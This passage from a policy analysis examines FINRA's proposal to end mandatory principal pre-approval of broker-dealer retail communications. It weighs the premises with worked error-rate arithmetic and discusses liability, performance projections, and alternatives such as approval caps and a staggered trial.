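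The premise also supports the opposite remedy. If approval fails because principals hurry, a regulator could require firms to give them more time.

### Premise 3: Firms can judge risk by category

A firm that approves only its riskier communications must first identify them. The table lists FINRA's eight factors and shows how much a firm can know about each without a person or software reading the communication.

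| Factor | Can the firm judge it without reading the item? |
|---|---|
| Nature and complexity of the product, and the firm's or representative's familiarity with it | Partly, if the drafter labels the product correctly |
| Qualifications and experience of whoever prepared, was paid for or endorsed the item | Partly, from registration records |
| Whether it makes a recommendation or promotes the firm's products or services | No |
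| Whether it promotes a product or service from an affiliate or another company | Partly, if the drafter labels the product correctly |
| Whether it appears tailored to a particular audience or person | Partly, from the mailing list and the tool's settings |
| Whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons | No |
| Medium and method of distribution | Yes |
| Past problems with the same people, products, services or methods | Yes, from the firm's records |

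The International Council for Derivative Trading believes that a supervisor can determine every factor except the preparer's qualifications "by inspection at the moment of review". This is mostly right, although a supervisor can't see a representative's familiarity with a product on the page either. But the firm needs the factors to decide whether a principal should inspect the item at all. The Council says that whether a note contains a recommendation is "knowable from the text", so someone or something has to read the text before the firm can decide.

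Software can do much of this reading. It should find nearly all performance figures and product names, but will probably do worse with implied recommendations. The premise is reasonable if FINRA means that a principal need not read each item, as long as the firm measures how often the software rates a risky item as low-risk.

The Council objects to the qualifications factor because a supervisor judging a paid social media promoter may have only the promoter's own account of their expertise. It suggests giving more weight to a credential that someone other than the holder can confirm and withdraw. It predicts that without such a test, firms will copy the factor into their manuals and ignore it in practice. The Council acknowledges that it sells credentials and would benefit from a rule that gave them weight. Its test is sensible but limited, because even a verifiable credential does not show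 whether a particular post is misleading.

FINRA's data give mixed support for sorting communications by category. A firm's experience is a useful predictor, since firms in their first year are far more likely than others to file non-compliant material. Self-published rankings or comparisons, which FINRA treats as riskier, are a much weaker predictor. From 2023 to 2025, 13.4% of fund communications containing them were non-compliant, compared with 9.6% of the 150,295 fund communications that firms filed after use. The communications with rankings or comparisons contained only about 1% of the faults in the two groups combined, so a firm that pre-approved only those would miss nearly all the faults. This comparison covers a small part of one factor and counts technical slips along with serious faults, so other factors, or several together, may predict serious faults better.

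How good does the sorting have to be? Suppose a principal who approves everything catches a share s₀ of the faulty items. If the firm sends the principal only its riskier categories, the principal has more time for each and catches a larger share, s₁, of the faulty items in them. Those categories contain a share f of all the faults. The change catches more faults if

f × s₁ > s₀, or f > s₀ / s₁.

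In the earlier example of 3,000 drafts a day, the 300 riskier drafts contained 96 of the 150 faults. Approving only those drafts would give one principal 72 seconds for each instead of 7.2. If the principal then caught 30% of the faults in the drafts they reviewed, up from 10%, they would catch 29 faults a day instead of 15. At those rates, they would catch as many faults as before even if the riskier drafts contained only a third of the total.

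At a firm whose principal already has 12 minutes for every draft, the extra time may not help. If s₀ and s₁ are equal, the riskier categories would have to contain more than 100% of the faults for risk-based approval to catch more of them, which is impossible. Such a firm would save money by approving fewer items, but its principal would catch fewer faults. So the argument that risk-based approval improves protection as well as saves money works only for firms whose principals are short of time.

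### Premise 4: Later checks protect about as well

FINRA accepts that its proposal may reduce oversight of some communications but does not expect "any material loss of investor protections". It reasons that the content standards will stay the same and that firms will have to train, document, monitor and follow up. It offers no figures comparing these measures with pre-approval.

FINRA is more cautious about a smaller part of the same proposal, under which firms would file fund rankings after first use instead of before. It concedes that investors might then act on misleading information before anyone corrects it. The same risk arises when a principal reviews a communication only after use, and FINRA's staff will not send a reply for most communications that firms don't file.

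A later check prevents only the harm that has not yet happened. If a firm reads a share r of its messages after use, recognizes a share s of the faulty ones, and finds each after a share d of its harm has occurred, it prevents

r × s × (1 − d)

of the total harm. A firm that read every message, recognized 60% of the faults and acted when half of the harm had occurred would prevent 30% of it. That is better than a hurried principal who stops 10% of faulty messages in advance. But reading everything afterwards takes as long as reading it beforehand, so an overloaded firm cannot do it. If the firm reads 1% of its messages, it prevents only 0.3% of the harm, unless one discovery leads it to repair a fault that affects many others.

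Later checks can therefore replace approval fairly well when faults share a cause, when software can find them, or when the harm builds slowly. They are a poor substitute when investors act on a one-time promotion the same day.

The proposal's wording leaves another gap. It requires surveillance to ensure that staff follow the firm's procedures. A firm could show that its staff categorized every item correctly and completed their training, and still not know how many of its communications were misleading. FINRA could close the gap by requiring firms to estimate the fault rate in the communications they exempt from approval.

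### Premise 5: Unchanged liability keeps firms careful

Firms would still be liable for misleading communications, but FINRA would find it harder to bring cases against them. At present, a firm that publishes a fund advertisement without a principal's approval has broken Rule 2210 whatever the advertisement contains, and FINRA can prove it from the missing record. Without mandatory pre-approval, FINRA would have to show that the content was non-compliant, that the firm's procedures were unreasonable, or that the firm did not follow them. The Council's proposal to name whoever validated a machine-written item would restore part of the record, but it would not show whether the validation was any good.

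Firms were also fully liable while FINRA was finding fault with a tenth of their required filings after use. Liability and mandatory approval together did not prevent those faults, so FINRA needs a reason to expect liability alone to do better. It could reply that many of the faults were technical and cost investors nothing, and that firms are much more careful to avoid serious ones. FINRA could test that reply by publishing separate figures for technical and serious faults.

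Investors can seek compensation themselves, usually through FINRA arbitration rather than in court. In a letter to FINRA, Veach (2026), a lawyer, reports that investors won 26% of final hearings in 2024 and less than a quarter in 2023, and that those who win do not always recover their full loss. These figures exclude settled claims, and the low success rate could partly reflect weak claims, but they suggest that a firm that refuses to settle has a good chance of paying nothing.

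FINRA is also reviewing those rules. The Public Investors Advocate Bar Association, an international group of lawyers who represent investors, objects that the recommendations in a separate notice would make it harder for investors to bring claims and easier for firms to have them dismissed before a hearing, and it urged FINRA to reject most of the recommendations (PIABA, 2026). FINRA also appears open to changing its enforcement process. Experts quoted in Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead* expect the changes to give firms more chances to defend themselves and easier ways to earn credit for cooperating. Credit could encourage firms to report their own mistakes, but smaller penalties would also weaken deterrence. FINRA's assessment of the communications proposal does not consider how several of these changes would work together.

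### Projections may arrive as approval loosens

The content that principals review is also changing. FINRA first suggested relaxing its ban on performance projections in 2017. The SEC's staff approved a 2023 version in July 2024, but the commissioners put that approval on hold within days. FINRA tried again in February 2026, and the SEC approved the new version in October, Almazora reported.

The 2023 version was much narrower, allowing projections only for investors who met certain criteria. NASAA (2026), the association of state and provincial regulators, notes that the vast majority of retail investors would not have qualified. It worries that ordinary investors will misread projections or rely on them too much. Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns* reports that NASAA asked FINRA to allow projections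 to retail investors only alongside a recommendation, and to require procedures ensuring that these investors have the expertise and resources to understand the risks.

The final rule requires instead that a projection be relevant to the likely finances and goals of its intended audience. FINRA has said that projections should go only to investors able to evaluate them. In June, FINRA (2026) added the record-keeping duty. It also dropped an explicit requirement that projections have a reasonable basis.

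PIABA opposed the rule altogether and argued that the industry has long regarded projections as "inherently misleading in most circumstances". PIABA (2026) defended the reasonable-basis requirement by citing similar requirements elsewhere in Rule 2210, including the one for retail communications that recommend a security. Notice 26-14, published nine days after FINRA amended the projections rule, would delete that requirement too.

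Some firms had told FINRA that a reasonable-basis requirement was redundant because the general standards already covered it. PIABA replied that a redundant requirement cannot be a burden. That is not quite right, since firms may have to document their compliance with each rule separately. But FINRA itself expects no significant economic benefit from deleting the provisions on recommendations. Even if a specific duty is legally redundant, it prompts the principal to look for the evidence behind a recommendation, which a general instruction to be fair and balanced may not.

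A principal must currently approve a retail communication that contains a projection. If FINRA adopts its July proposal unchanged, each firm will decide whether to keep requiring that approval. Most would probably keep it, because projections are an obvious risk and many firms will be new to them. Firms that also act as investment advisers already have procedures for deciding who may see hypothetical performance, but other brokers will have to write their own. FINRA's risk factors include "performance data" without making clear whether that covers projections, and FINRA could easily name them.

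The two changes would probably not take effect together. Firms are likely to be using projections for months before the SEC decides on the approval duty, so FINRA could examine a sample of those that principals have approved before it lets firms exempt any from approval.

### The case for keeping the rule

Neither NASAA nor PIABA appears to have published a letter on Notice 26-14, so their letters on other proposals are the best guide to their possible objections. In a letter on FINRA's wider review of its rules, NASAA (2025) argued that changes should be "narrow and targeted" and should put investor protection first. Replacing a blanket duty with each firm's own judgment is hard to describe as narrow. But both groups might accept risk-based approval with enough safeguards, so it would be wrong to count them as opponents.

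A good case for the present rule starts with the problems FINRA wants to solve. Several concern where the duty applies, such as how to classify social media posts and AI-written material. FINRA could redraw those lines and leave the duty in place for everything else. Firms would still have to make these classifications under the proposal, because promotion and distribution are both among the risk factors they would weigh, along with six others. Mistakes would be less serious for firms, though, since misjudging one factor would not automatically break the rule.

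Investors also have limited ability to protect themselves. FINRA reports that in early findings from a survey by its investor education foundation, half of the respondents were willing to put money into a hypothetical investment that promised very high returns and no risk. A principal would recognize a promise that crude at once, so even a quick look before publication could prevent a great deal of harm, although software could catch most such claims too.

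Competition could also push firms to reduce pre-approval they would otherwise keep. FINRA expects its proposal to shorten the time between writing a communication and sending it. A firm that still approves everything will be slower than a rival that does not, and its sales staff will point this out. Careful firms might then cut back on approval even though they do not believe that doing so is safe. A common rule prevents this because every firm faces the same delay.

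Finally, the change would be hard to reverse. Firms that stop approving most items will assign their principals to other work and design their sales tools for immediate release. If FINRA found after three years that misleading promotions had doubled, it would have to persuade firms to rebuild departments they had closed.

Supporters of ending pre-approval have a strong answer to these objections at firms where approval is already a formality. There the rule creates a record of protection but provides little of it, and may discourage the firm from building something better. The case for keeping the rule is strongest at firms with few communications and enough time to read them, where approval takes little work and probably catches some faults. FINRA has not published the information needed to tell how many firms fall into each group.

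### Approval for a fixed list

Like Canada's regulator, FINRA could require approval for certain categories of communication and leave the rest to firms. It already proposes requiring approval for retail research reports, and it could add other categories. Mannello, who supports the change, names recommendations, performance information, complex products and promotional claims as higher-risk. The list could reasonably also include projections, everything from a firm in its first year, and the first use of a new AI tool or template.

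But if all promotional claims stayed on the list, a principal would still have to approve nearly everything that needs approval now, because Rule 2210 already exempts retail communications that neither recommend nor promote anything. To reduce approvals much, the list would have to leave out some promotion, such as advertisements for the firm's name, its opening hours or a simple account with no performance figures.

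An examiner could easily check whether a firm had followed the list. But volume would remain a problem within the listed categories, since the 300 riskier drafts in the earlier example would still need ten principals to review them.

### A limit on approvals per principal

FINRA could also cap the number of items one principal may approve in a day. A firm with more drafts than its principals could approve under the cap would have to employ more principals or generate fewer drafts, and FINRA could check compliance from the timestamps on approvals. Unlike the proposal, a cap would deal directly with hurried approval.

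A simple cap on the number of items a principal can approve would be crude. A principal can check a ten-word banner in a minute but may need two hours for a long brochure, so a cap would encourage firms to combine short pieces into long ones. A minimum reading time based on length would be fairer, but would not ensure that the principal spent it reading. FINRA might do better to require any principal who approves more than, say, 60 items a day to show, by catching planted faults, that the reviews still work.

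A cap would also need a fixed list of the categories a principal must approve. If firms could set the list themselves, a firm that reached its limit could move some items into a category that needs no approval.

### A trial with published error rates

FINRA has tested other changes before making them permanent. It ran a six-month pilot before adopting a program that lets firms resubmit corrected communications for review without an extra fee. It also tested remote inspections of brokers' offices for nearly two years before seeking a permanent rule (Shaw, 2026, *FINRA moves to make remote inspections permanent for brokerages*).

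FINRA could test the new approval rule by randomly staggering its start dates and comparing firms that had dropped prior approval with those still waiting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12%, it would need about 3,800 filings in each group if every filing were independent. Filings from one firm tend to resemble each other, so they add less information than independent ones would. If each firm contributed 100 filings and the within-firm correlation were 0.05, FINRA would need about six times as many, or 23,000 in each group. Firms make about 60,000 required filings a year, so a one-year trial is feasible if most of the large filers take part.

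Firms in the trial would have to file exactly what investors first saw. Otherwise, a firm might correct a fault during the principal approval required before filing, then file the corrected version. FINRA would also need to collect samples of social media posts and promotions of individual stocks, which firms generally do not file. Without them, the trial would mostly measure fund advertising, where there is little sign of a surge in AI-written material.

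A trial would delay relief for firms that already have too much to review, and some investors would see misleading items that a principal might have stopped. FINRA could limit both drawbacks by starting with high-volume firms and lower-risk categories, and by ending the trial early if serious faults rose sharply. The trial would also let FINRA compare the faults that reach investors with and without a principal's approval, a comparison missing from the notice.
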